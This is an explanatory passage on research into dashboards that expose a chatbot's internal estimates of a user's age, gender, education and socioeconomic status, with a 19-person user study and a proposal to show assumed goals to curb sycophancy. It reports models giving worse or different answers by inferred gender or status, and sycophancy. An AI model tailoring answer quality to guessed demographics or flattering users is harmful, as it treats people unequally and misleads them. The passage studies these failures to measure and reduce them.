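A display based on the model's internal activity does not rely on the model's own explanations. Chen and colleagues built one that showed the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let the user change them. They tested it with 19 people, most of them students or researchers. After six messages, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. Across all messages, the estimates were right more often for men (70 percent) than for women (59 percent).

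Participants liked having control, and nearly half found biased answers by changing the settings. One man who asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives got an eight-day one after he set his status to low. But correcting the display didn't always improve the answers. A woman who got better answers with the gender set to male said that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Seven participants also worried about privacy, and five felt uncomfortable seeing the model's guesses about them.

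It would be better for a chatbot to show users what it assumes about their goals. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) prompts models to state what they assume a user is seeking, and uses the corresponding internal signals to reduce their sycophancy. An investment chatbot could similarly show "assumed risk tolerance: low" beside its recommendation, and the user could correct it without discussing gender.

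But users may not act on such information. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designing chatbots for emotional support saw predictions of the chatbot's personality. The display increased their trust but didn't change their behaviour in the way the researchers had expected. A trial for advice should therefore measure whether users correct the chatbot's wrong assumptions, and whether doing so narrows the gap between men's and women's final recommendations.
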